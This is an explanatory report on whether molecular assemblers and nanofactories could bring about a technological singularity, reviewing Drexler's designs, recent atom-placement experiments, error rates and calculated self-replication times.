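# Could molecular assemblers trigger a singularity? Their effect on computing and how fast they could multiply

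## What assemblers are and why they were expected to bring a singularity

A molecular assembler is a proposed molecular machine that guides chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. The wider technology of using molecular machines to build complex objects to atomic specification is called molecular nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler named the assembler and argued that it would let people build almost anything they could design, including more assemblers. Nobody has yet built one of the general kind he described. Since the 1980s, some forecasters have held that assemblers would set off a technological singularity, a period in which technology changes too quickly for ordinary forecasting, mainly because assemblers could make computers far more powerful than those built with silicon chips and could multiply within hours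 or days.

### How an assembler would work

Chemists mostly build molecules by mixing smaller ones in a vessel and letting them collide, so how the molecules happen to meet decides which ones react and where. This works well for long chains, because a growing chain has only one bonding site, at its end, but it works badly for solid lumps. Drexler gives the example of a rounded molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, where the chemist wants to replace just the one "five up and three across" from some bump. Mixing will rarely achieve this, because small molecules drifting in a liquid are likely to react with neighbouring hydrogens instead.

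An assembler would grip a large molecule and bring a small reactive one against a chosen spot on it. This is called mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking a chosen chemical bond by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle add that the machine's push can also supply energy, so it could drive reactions that would not run on their own.

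Freitas and Merkle quote a description of an assembler that looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape and converts it into mechanical signals that move the arm and change the molecular tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in fuel for the motors and groups of atoms for the arm to attach. The assembler's estimated speed is based on enzymes, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules a second.

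Every living cell already contains something like an assembler, the ribosome, which makes proteins by reading a strand of RNA and joining amino acids in the order the strand specifies. It works at ordinary temperatures, amid constant thermal jostling. Freitas and Merkle treat it as the best-known biological case of molecular machinery that positions its parts, and Drexler relied on it heavily. Because molecular machines already perform a range of basic functions, and parts with those functions can combine into complex machines, he concluded that assemblers are definitely feasible.

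The comparison with ribosomes fails for the abilities that make assemblers interesting. A ribosome handles only amino acids and adds them only to the end of a chain, which then folds under weak forces into a soft structure. An assembler would use a wide range of reactive molecules, attach them anywhere on the workpiece, move and turn the pieces in three dimensions under program control, and build stiff solids such as diamond. No cell makes diamond fibre. Drexler has a sensible explanation: evolution specialised the whole DNA and ribosome system for making proteins, and living things cannot stop making proteins while they switch to another system. Still, without a natural example, ribosomes show only that programmed construction with molecules is possible, not how far it can go with stiff materials. They also leave the accuracy of assemblers uncertain. The DNA-copying machinery in some cells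 makes less than one error in 100 billion operations, but it relies on enzymes that proofread the copy, and Drexler allowed that assemblers might need the same.

People also exaggerated the claims about assemblers as they repeated them. The phrase "Universal Assemblers", a section heading in *Engines of Creation*, caught on, but Freitas and Merkle point out that the same book warns that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

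### From assemblers to nanofactories

A single assembler would be too slow to make anything visible. By Drexler's comparison, an arm placing a million atoms a second would need about as long to build a fly as the time since the dinosaurs were young. In 1986 he proposed using a vat of free-floating assemblers, which would first copy themselves in enormous numbers and then, on new instructions, link up and build a product such as a rocket engine.

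Six years later, in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed the nanofactory, a desktop-sized or larger factory in which many fixed molecular machines build large products, including more nanofactories. As Freitas and Merkle summarise the design, it would take in a solution of small organic molecules and produce objects of about a kilogram, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. The material would pass through ten stages, with larger machines joining larger parts at each one, a process called convergent assembly. No single machine would have to copy itself, as long as the factory as a whole could make the parts of another factory. In a letter added to the 2007 edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called self-replicating assemblers needlessly complex and inefficient. People still use "assembler" for both designs, and the difference matters little for the singularity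 argument because both would multiply.

Most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology is not molecular nanotechnology, which is defined by control over where each atom goes rather than by small size. People used the word "nanotechnology" loosely from early on. Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974, and by 1990 the head of a Cornell laboratory was using it for chip-making methods pushed to smaller sizes, an MIT chemist for synthetic organic chemistry, and Drexler for self-replicating microscopic robots controlled by tiny mechanical computers. Today it usually refers to nanomaterials, which are powders, coatings and fibres with some feature a few billionths of a metre across. Manufacturers make these in bulk without that control over atoms, so a growing market for them is very weak evidence that assemblers are getting closer.

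### What "singularity" means here

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The word has since taken on several meanings, and the assembler argument works better for some of them than for others.

The best-known meaning of "singularity" comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used the word for the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He argued that such entities would make progress much faster, partly by creating still more intelligent entities. People could no longer forecast what follows, because their models of the world are based on the assumption that nothing is more intelligent than they are. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential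 to the singularity and wrote that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

I. J. Good, a British mathematician whom Vinge quotes, had already described the mechanism behind Vinge's event in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His reasoning applies however the first such machine comes about.

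In a third, economic sense, a singularity is a sudden jump in the rate of growth. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote and study nanotechnology, expects nanofactories to bring one. Foresight's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* puts the future doubling time of capital at days or less, whereas an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Such a jump would upend human affairs without requiring any mind smarter than a person's, so by Vinge's standard it would be the glut rather than a singularity.

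The argument that assemblers would bring a singularity through better computers uses the word in Vinge's sense, including Good's mechanism, because its last step is a machine more intelligent than people. The economic version requires only factories that copy themselves. Discussions of nanotechnology often switch between these two arguments, which makes the case look stronger than it is, because evidence for fast-copying factories is not evidence for superhuman minds. In this report, "takeoff" means the stretch of rapidly accelerating progress that leads to a singularity, and "trigger" means the technology whose arrival starts the takeoff.

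Vinge's essay lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Assemblers are not among them, but they could help with the first three, which Vinge says depend in large part on better hardware.

Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen, and that passage probably makes the best case for assemblers, although he does not use it that way. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines expected computers to match the human brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally assumed, which could leave 1992 hardware short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If this second minority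 was right, Vinge thought, progress in chips might level off before a singularity could happen. A technology able to take computing far beyond the limits of chips could then determine whether one happens at all. If ordinary chips are enough, assemblers would only speed up progress already under way.

### The argument in four links

Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Machines can place atoms reliably, one after another, where a design calls for them. (See "Placing atoms one by one: what laboratories can do".)
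2. Machines that place atoms can build more of themselves, quickly enough to become plentiful. (See "How a nanofactory would copy itself, and the doubling times its designers calculated" and "What would slow the doubling".)
3. Those machines can build much better computers than other methods can. (See "How computers built by assemblers would work, and how much better they would be" and "Whether computing and communications would gain most".)
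4. Those computers yield greater-than-human intelligence. (See "How more computing could start a takeoff".)

All four links have to hold, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each link an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 41 percent chance.

The first three links are questions of chemistry and engineering, which calculation and experiment can address. The fourth is about the nature of intelligence, and Drexler knew it was the least certain. He thought engineers could be as confident of assemblers as their predecessors had been of Moon rockets decades before Sputnik. But he thought programming a real artificial intelligence would take new science, which put it "beyond firm projection".

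He proposed to get around the difficulty by copying the brain. Molecular machines would study it cell by cell, and engineers would then connect artificial neurons in the same pattern, without needing to understand why that pattern produces thought. In link 4, assemblers would therefore supply both the instruments that map the brain and the hardware that runs the copy. The plan still assumes that the instruments can capture everything about a neuron that matters.

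Link 4 also doesn't require the computers to come from assemblers. If other computers would suffice, the first three links may all be sound and still play no part in starting the takeoff.

### How the idea developed

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one the way they wanted. In a 1981 passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler proposed learning to design proteins and then using them to make machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision.

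*Engines of Creation* applied this idea to computers and then to minds. Its first chapter presents the nanocomputer, a computer whose logic and memory parts are built to atomic precision, as an obviously important breakthrough. The fifth chapter estimates how fast such hardware might think. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches of the 1980s were a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under a hundred metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Drexler took the smaller ratio and supposed a brainlike device that thinks a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times the heat. He pictured a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts and cooled by three tons of water a minute. It would finish a year of one engineer's design work every ten seconds. The arithmetic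 is correct, since ten seconds at that speed equals ten million seconds of thought, or about 350 eight-hour days.

Drexler thought experiments would slow such a system less than one might expect, because assemblers could build tiny apparatus in minutes and run a million tests at once. He expected a "great upward leap" in which many technologies quickly reach the limits set by natural law and then level off. He therefore predicted where the leap would end, whereas Vinge declined to say what lies beyond his singularity.

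Drexler called the speed estimate crude, and it is, because it compares parts and assumes that someone has worked out how to put them together. Vinge questioned how much speed alone would achieve. He called a human-level mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Engineers, unlike dogs, design computers, so speeding up an engineer's mind may be enough to start Good's loop, though this is a weaker claim than saying that a machine would outthink everyone.

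Computation remained central to the technical work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, advised Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). According to the abstract, Drexler first assembled tools for analysing machines with moving parts of molecular precision, then used them to design systems for computing and manufacturing. Popular accounts also put computers first. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* begins its list of consequences with computer hardware shrunk to molecular-sized switches and wires.

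By 2005, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, assemblers no longer had the main role. In his account, AI starts the singularity and assemblers make it larger. He describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and self-improving AI. Nanotechnology gives the thinking machines very fast three-dimensional circuits and control over matter, and it puts microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries to extend human thought. But the machines reach human level through the steady growth of computing power and the reverse engineering of the brain, not through assemblers. Foresight describes a two-way relation, in which nanofactories make cheap, powerful computers and AI designs products for the nanofactories. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has claimed that either technology leads to the other.

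## Placing atoms one by one: what laboratories can do

Researchers have been able to slide single atoms across a surface since 1989. Building a solid object is harder, because each new atom has to form a strong chemical bond with the atoms already there. In the most advanced work of this kind, the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies added carbon to silicon two atoms at a time in 2026, in patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms. About one step in fifteen failed. To make a part that takes a million steps, an assembler would have to fail much less often than once in a million steps. Drexler's designs also assume speeds tens of millions of times higher than a laboratory microscope reaches today.

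### Moving atoms with a microscope

Nearly all of this work relies on the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) above a surface that conducts electricity. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current drops about tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre the gap widens. As the needle sweeps back and forth, a control circuit moves it up and down to keep the current steady. A computer turns these movements into a picture in which single atoms can appear as bumps.

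The needle can also push and pull atoms. In 1989 IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms on a chilled nickel crystal to spell the company's name. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms*, this took many hours and possibly days. Xenon slides easily because it barely bonds to anything, so moving it shows little about how hard an assembler's work would be. In diamond or silicon, neighbouring atoms share electrons in covalent bonds, which take far more energy to break.

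During the 1990s researchers learned to break covalent bonds with the needle's current, knocking chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. When they then let in a gas, its molecules stick to the bare spots, and laboratories have used this method to make single-atom transistors. However, the gas molecules land at random angles. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, point out that this method has placed atoms with atomic precision for only a few starting molecules and elements, such as phosphorus and arsenic.

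The other obstacle is the needle itself. To use it as a chemical tool, operators have to know which atoms sit at its end, and they usually don't. They recondition a needle by touching it to the surface or applying voltage pulses, which leaves a different arrangement of atoms each time. When CBN's researchers tried such methods on silicon needles, producing one good crystalline end took from a few hours to a month.

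### CBN's inverted microscope

CBN's solution was to swap the roles of the needle and the surface. In an inverted-mode STM, the moving probe is blunt and flat, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the surface. Chemists make these molecules in bulk by ordinary synthesis, so their structure is known in advance. The probe carries the workpiece to the molecules, which serve as fixed tools.

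Barrera and colleagues describe the procedure, which takes place in a very high vacuum at about 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero:

1. The team etches a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heats it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. Its point becomes blunt and ends in a clean, flat terrace of silicon crystal tens of nanometres across. The team then covers the terrace with a layer of single hydrogen atoms.
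2. They scatter tool molecules thinly over a second piece of silicon. Each molecule has a rigid cage containing one germanium atom, three legs that bond to the silicon, and a head made of two carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap.
3. As the probe passes over an upright molecule, current flows through the molecule and produces a picture of the probe's flat end, with its rows of atoms visible.
4. The operators raise the voltage to about 4 volts, which breaks off the iodine. The exposed carbon atom has an unpaired electron and reacts readily.
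5. They line the molecule up with one chosen hydrogen atom, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together by 0.2 nanometres. They then back off and take another picture. If nothing has changed, they try again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.
6. After a reaction, they move the probe to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

The calculated energies show why pushing works. The hydrogen atom's energy would be about 2 electronvolts lower on the carbon than on the silicon. (An electronvolt is a unit of energy; breaking one of the strong bonds in these experiments takes about five.) But when the surfaces are a tenth of a nanometre too far apart, the atom must first cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. Heat at 4 kelvin supplies less than a thousandth of an electronvolt, so the atom stays put. Closing the gap shrinks the barrier until it vanishes.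 Mechanical motion therefore drives the reaction without help from heat or current, which is mechanosynthesis in the strict sense.

In the early tests of December 2025, removing a single hydrogen atom was very reliable, but hitting the intended one was much less so. The experiments removed exactly one atom in 27 of 28 trials, 20 times from the intended spot and seven times from the wrong place. In the other trial, the tool broke between approaches, and the next push went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large patch of the probe. When the team went on to remove a second hydrogen atom, to leave a pair of bare sites, all 24 attempts removed one atom and 21 hit the right one. At these rates, a first attempt at a particular pair of bare sites would succeed about 62 percent of the time.

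### Adding carbon and removing silicon

An assembler has to add material as well as remove it. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (May 2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues describe using the same tool molecule to leave its two carbon atoms on the probe. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough in the probe's silicon surface. When the uncapped tool approached, its outer carbon bonded to one of the bare silicon atoms. As the tool pulled back, the bond between its carbon and germanium broke, and the carbon pair tipped over and bonded to the second bare silicon atom. This transfer ran at zero voltage, but the team had used voltage to prepare the site and uncap the tool.

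By repeating the process with a new tool each time, the team placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X. Placed pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The team also set a second pair on top of a first one, producing a previously unreported chain of four carbon atoms that bridged the trough. Bonding one pair to another is probably the more important result for assemblers, because a solid can only grow if new carbon bonds to carbon already in place.

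The team measured the yield of each step, meaning how often it worked, in a sequence that ends with two four-carbon chains side by side. The last column below multiplies these yields together.

| Step | Successes | Yield | Chance that all steps so far succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
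| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

An eight-carbon pattern should therefore come out right about 70 percent of the time, not counting failures in preparing the sites and uncapping the tools. Of the 351 transfers, 24 went wrong. In nine of those, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surrounding surface instead of leaving its carbon. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the tool bends sideways, the hydrogen tunnels across to it, or the positioning is slightly off.

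An STM picture does not show which element each atom is, so the team had to infer what it had made. The pictures looked the same over many repeats, they resembled simulated images of the intended structures, and calculations predicted that those structures would form. However, the simulated picture of the four-carbon chain has a fine detail that is missing from the real one, which the team attributes to limited resolution. The case for these structures is strong, but it depends more on calculation than readers might assume from a success count such as 184 out of 197.

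The preparation of the site matters a great deal. Blue, Morin and colleagues pressed the same tool against bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, June 2026). The tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. In many other attempts it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. At that success rate, the team could rarely aim for a pattern of more than about five steps.

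They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. In the original tool, a carbon–germanium bond holds the carbon pair, with a calculated strength of 5.21 electronvolts. The bond that the pair forms with the surface is almost as strong, at 5.18. Replacing the germanium atom with carbon raised the calculated strength of the tool's bond to 5.49, so the tool should keep its carbon pair and pull away the silicon atom bonded to it. It did so in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Blue and colleagues attribute this to the exchange of a single atom, which is consistent with the calculated bond strengths. However, they had also shortened the tool's legs to limit the ways it could sit on the surface, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

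Even with no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could be nearly 2 percent. Success here also means only that the right kind of reaction occurred. In some cases the tool removed one silicon atom but left its partner loose on the surface. The team could still use the new tool to cut an L-shaped pattern at 77 kelvin by removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence.

All of these results come from one company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. It treats the data behind the June paper as its intellectual property, although academics can ask to see more. Freitas and Merkle, who have argued for assemblers for decades, co-wrote all three papers. The results would be much more convincing if an independent laboratory repeated them, though none of this makes them wrong.

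### How errors add up

Yields above 90 percent are impressive for chemistry on single molecules but far too low for building anything large without repair. If each step works 93 percent of the time, nine steps will all succeed about half the time, and 100 steps will all succeed about once in 1,400 tries. A part that takes a million steps has only a 37 percent chance of being perfect, even with an error rate of one per million steps. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes an error rate of about one in ten million, and CBN's transfers fail roughly 700,000 times as often.

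In *Nanosystems*, Drexler aimed much lower still, at around one error in 10¹⁵ operations at room temperature. The reasoning concerns heat. Thermal jostling sometimes pushes a reaction towards a wrong outcome, and if that outcome costs an extra energy *E*, its probability is roughly

*P* ≈ e^(−*E*/*kT*)

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a penalty of 0.9 electronvolts brings the error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. A stiff machine can impose such a penalty, because bending its arm far enough to reach the wrong atom takes a lot of energy. The calculation is reasonable for the kind of error it covers.

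CBN's errors mostly had causes other than heat. At 4 kelvin *kT* is so small that heat could hardly cause any mistakes, yet 7 percent of the carbon transfers failed. The suspected causes include flexible tools, imprecise positioning and unwanted reactions with neighbouring atoms. Better engineering could reduce all of these, and a machine designed for the job would presumably be stiffer than a molecule on three legs. But the thermal formula gives no upper bound on these errors, so Drexler's figure is better read as a design target than as a forecast of a real machine's performance.

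If a machine could detect and undo every bad step, a step that works 93 percent of the time would need 1.08 attempts on average, and the finished part would be perfect. Any error that the machine missed or could not reverse would remain in the part, so a million-step part would require a rate of such errors well below one in a million steps. Cells also detect and undo errors when they copy DNA.

CBN already checks each step with a picture, and it has begun to repair some errors. When a tool left a loose silicon atom on the surface, Blue and colleagues used another tool to pick it up. Barrera and colleagues found that scanning can make a bare site hop to the neighbouring silicon atom, which can correct some near misses. Other errors look harder to undo. The last step of the eight-carbon sequence sometimes produced the same wrong structure, in which the new carbon may have bonded to the neighbouring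 chain. The team does not yet know how this happens. After the push that went too deep in the hydrogen experiment, the team had to recoat the whole probe with hydrogen.

A factory could also build small parts, test them and throw away the bad ones. If each step worked 99.9 percent of the time, about nine in ten parts built in 100 steps would be correct. One error in a thousand steps is a far easier target than one in ten million, and nanofactory designs already assemble large products from small parts. The factory would still need a quick way to test each part and a reliable way to join them.

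### How fast atoms go down

CBN's papers focus on yields, and the clearest timing for this type of instrument comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used a machine-learning system to steer an ordinary STM needle and arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper at 9.7 kelvin. One program finds the molecules in each picture, another assigns them to target positions, and a third chooses the voltage, current and speed for each drag. The third program learned by reinforcement, receiving up to 10 points for moving a molecule closer to its target and 100 for getting it there. Because molecules tend to get stuck, the system steers them along the rows of copper atoms, where they slide most easily.

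The system arranged 37 molecules in a regular pattern that makes the electrons at the copper surface behave like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Measurements of the surface's conductance confirmed the effect. The job took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, at roughly a minute per move, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which reprints the US Department of Energy's September announcement. That is about 40 minutes for each molecule in the finished pattern. The announcement first describes the AI as working for more than 25 hours without a human operator, but later describes the process as semi-automated. According to the research paper, a person reconditioned the needle when its tip changed and moves began to fail.

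The Oak Ridge experiment demonstrated automation more than assembly, since the molecules lie separately on the copper and do not bond to one another. In a smaller test pattern, the system counted a move as successful if the molecule ended up within 0.3 nanometres of its target, about twice the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond. Mechanosynthesis requires much finer aim. Still, automating the choice of settings should help work like CBN's, which also involves long series of small, repetitive approaches and images.

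At one operation per minute, an instrument produces almost no material. A CBN-style instrument that placed one carbon pair every minute, without stopping or failing, would place about 526,000 pairs in a year. This rate is generous, because each transfer involves several pictures. Together, the pairs would weigh 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ grams. A typical bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹² grams, so placing that much carbon would take around 50,000 years.

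Drexler's arm, at a million atoms a second, would be 30 million times faster, but would still place less than a billionth of a gram of carbon in a year. The reaction itself probably doesn't limit the laboratory's speed, since most of the time goes on scanning, lining up and checking. A small, stiff machine that repeated the same motion without scanning could in principle go much faster. However, it would lack the images that make repair possible, so speed and accuracy are harder to achieve together than separately.

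Other methods of moving atoms are already faster. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that in 2026 a team led by MIT used an electron beam to create more than 40,000 tiny defects in a room-temperature crystal in about 40 minutes, or some 17 a second. That is about a thousand times faster than one STM move a minute. The beam shifts columns of chromium atoms inside a piece of chromium sulfur bromide about 13 nanometres thick, and software keeps the beam on target to within a few trillionths of a metre. But the beam only rearranges atoms that are already in the crystal, and the team thinks the way chromium bonds in this material probably helped. This is weak evidence for assemblers, although it shows how much a good control system can speed up work on single atoms.

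### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known argument that assemblers cannot work at all came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C₆₀. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in 2001, Smalley pointed out that when two atoms bond, some five to fifteen atoms around them shift at the same time, all within about a nanometre. He concluded that a machine would need to control every one of these atoms, which would take many tiny arms. Because the arms are also made of atoms, they could not all fit into the space. This is the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the arm's atoms would bond to the atom they carry, so the arm often could not let go. Smalley considered both problems fundamental.

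Drexler replied that assemblers do not need a finger for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes have none, yet they control where reactions happen by holding whole molecules in the right position. An assembler's tool would likewise bring one reactive group to one spot, while ordinary bonds in the workpiece kept the surrounding atoms in place. Designers could deal with stickiness by choosing a tool that grips its cargo less tightly than the workpiece does.

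The two argued again in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water, which rules out materials such as silicon and steel. Drexler answered that the proposed factories would use neither enzymes nor water, and would position reactive molecules mechanically. Neither persuaded the other, and Smalley died in 2005. At the time, nobody could point to an experiment that added carbon to a solid the way Drexler described.

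CBN's experiments now provide one, and they refute both objections in the strong form Smalley gave them. A single tool molecule, with no extra fingers, forms a covalent bond at a chosen place and then lets go of its cargo 93 percent of the time. It does this in a vacuum, on silicon, with no water or enzymes.

Both problems do occur in a weaker form. On bare silicon the tool released its carbon only 54 percent of the time, and which bond broke seems to depend on fine details of the tool and the surface. Calculations cannot yet reliably predict the effect of those details. For the hydrogen-covered surface, they showed the tool's own bond to be very slightly the stronger of the two, yet that bond nearly always broke. Crowding may also matter. The step with the lowest yield, 84 percent, required the tool to work right beside a finished four-carbon chain. With only 32 attempts the drop could be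 chance, but building a dense solid would present the same difficulty at nearly every step.

Smalley's doubts about the range of possible chemistry also remain unresolved. CBN has shown only a few reactions on one kind of surface, and a four-carbon chain lying across a trough is far simpler than a block of diamond. The carbon transfers took place at 4 kelvin and the silicon removals at no more than 77 kelvin, whereas Drexler's machines are meant to run at room temperature. Chemists make the tools in flasks, and each tool works for only one transfer, so an assembler would need some way to reload its tools, and a machine that copied itself would also have to make them.

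## How a nanofactory would copy itself, and the doubling times its designers calculated

Laboratories still place atoms far too unreliably to build a molecular machine, so nobody has measured how quickly one copies itself. Several designers have calculated how long copying would take once the chemistry works. Drexler's figures are 17 minutes for a free-floating assembler and about an hour for a desktop nanofactory. A more detailed design from 2003 would take roughly half a day, and other calculations range from two thousandths of a second to 28 hours.

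### Dividing atoms by speed

A machine that contains *N* atoms and places *R* atoms per second can build a copy of itself in a time

*T* = *N* / *R*

provided that it makes all of its own parts and keeps all of its arms busy. In a passage of *Engines of Creation* that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, Drexler allowed a million atoms for each arm and about 100 million for a simple computer. The total came to less than 150 million, which he raised to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, a billion atoms take 1,000 seconds. At one atom a minute, roughly the pace of today's microscopes, they would take about 1,900 years.

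One such machine working alone would build 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies also build copies, so after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion machines, and Drexler wrote that in less than a day they would weigh a ton. His arithmetic is right. The 68 billion machines would weigh about a milligram, but another eight hours of doubling would bring them to a tonne.

Adding arms doesn't necessarily speed up the copying. J. Storrs Hall points out in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* that a second arm doesn't help if it makes the machine twice as complex as well as twice as fast, because *N* and *R* both double. The designer has to get more output from each atom of machinery, and Hall expected to do so with specialised machines that are simpler and faster.

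The formula also assumes that a copy starts work only when it is complete. If every new part could start work as soon as it was made, the machines would double their mass in 69 percent of the time *T*. After twenty copying times, there would be 463 times as many machines as the formula gives, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

### From feedstock to product

In the nanofactory described in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, a sorting mechanism picks the right molecules out of a liquid and orients them. Conveyor belts then carry them through molecular mills. Each mill is an assembly line of fixed stations that repeat the same reactions on every part that passes, so it makes one kind of part very quickly. The mills turn out blocks up to a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Programmable arms join these into larger and larger blocks, and can also build unusual blocks that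 don't justify their own mill. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the mass of the whole system as about a kilogram. Since it produces about a kilogram an hour, it could copy itself in about an hour, if it can make every part it contains.

Convergent assembly, the joining of small blocks into larger ones, takes only minutes in a simplified version by Merkle. At each stage, a machine joins eight cubes into one cube twice as wide. About 30 stages lead from a nanometre to a metre, because doubling a length 30 times multiplies it by about a billion. Suppose the last machine needs 100 seconds to join eight half-metre cubes. A machine half its size, moving at the same speed, has half as far to go and finishes in 50 seconds, so four such machines can supply the eight cubes in 100 seconds. The same reasoning applies at every stage down to the smallest machines, which have about 100 billionths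 of a second for each job.

The final stage takes 100 seconds and the earlier stages take 50 seconds, 25 seconds and so on, adding about another 100, so the first product comes out after about 200 seconds. After that, the factory delivers a cubic metre every 100 seconds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the factory's volume at about 16 cubic metres, and at that rate the factory would copy itself in about 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes.

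These times assume that nearly every block is good. The factory can discard faulty blocks, but Freitas and Merkle cite a warning from the researcher Tad Hogg that output falls steeply if it has to discard too many. The drop usually comes suddenly, at a particular defect rate.

### A factory designed in more detail

*Nanosystems* described the factory's layout only in general terms and relied on mills that nobody had studied closely. In 2003 Chris Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, set out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* to fill in the details of power, cooling, control and how the factory would keep working when parts fail. He assumed the chemistry would work. The design starts from a fabricator, a programmable machine about 200 nanometres across that can make blocks of its own size.

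The factory's basic unit contains a computer and 13,122 fabricators, of which 8,192 work and 4,930 are spares. It needs the spares because background radiation would damage some ten billion fabricators across the factory in each production run. Small cranes collect the finished blocks and press them together, eight at a time. When the blocks' ridged faces meet and interlock, the ridges split and spread apart, and a sliver of diamond slips into each gap and locks the joint. After 19 stages of joining, the blocks form a cube 10.5 centimetres wide, weighing up to 4 kilograms.

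The factory would measure about 94 by 92 by 41 centimetres and weigh 9.4 kilograms without its coolant. It would draw about 200 kilowatts and take three hours to make the 4-kilogram cube. Nearly all of that time would be spent making the smallest blocks, because carrying and joining them would take only seconds.

The three-hour estimate is the weakest number in the design. It comes from an earlier assembler design of Merkle's, which would take 28 hours to place a billion atoms because it received its instructions as pressure pulses through a liquid. With a computer beside it, the same mechanism could run about ten times faster, which cuts the time to about three hours. Merkle told Phoenix that a further tenfold increase in speed should be possible with care, which would cut it to about 15 minutes. Phoenix thought this might be too aggressive, and described even the three-hour estimate as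 "plausible, though not defensible".

The factory weighs more than twice as much as the product of one run, so a copy needs two or three runs. Another run to replace blocks spoiled by radiation brings the total to three or four runs, or nine to twelve hours. The same paper's overview gives "as little as fifteen hours", while *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports twelve. The fifteen hours may refer to building a factory twice as big, for which Phoenix allows five or six runs. The copy would also have to come out folded, since the factory has about 300 times the volume of its product. Most of that volume is empty space, and Phoenix thinks a copy could unfold from a package of 3.5 litres.

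Phoenix also calculated that getting from a single fabricator to the full factory would take about 40 days, if every design worked the first time. Each machine would build one with twice the capacity, and the process would require about 60 successive designs and 250 to 300 runs.

### Specialised mills and general-purpose arms

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares two systems of 500 billion atoms each, one made of specialised mills and the other of general-purpose arms. The mill system would copy itself in one second and the arm system in 40. The mills would need 28 seconds to reach an output of half a cubic millimetre of diamond per second, and the arms about 21 minutes.

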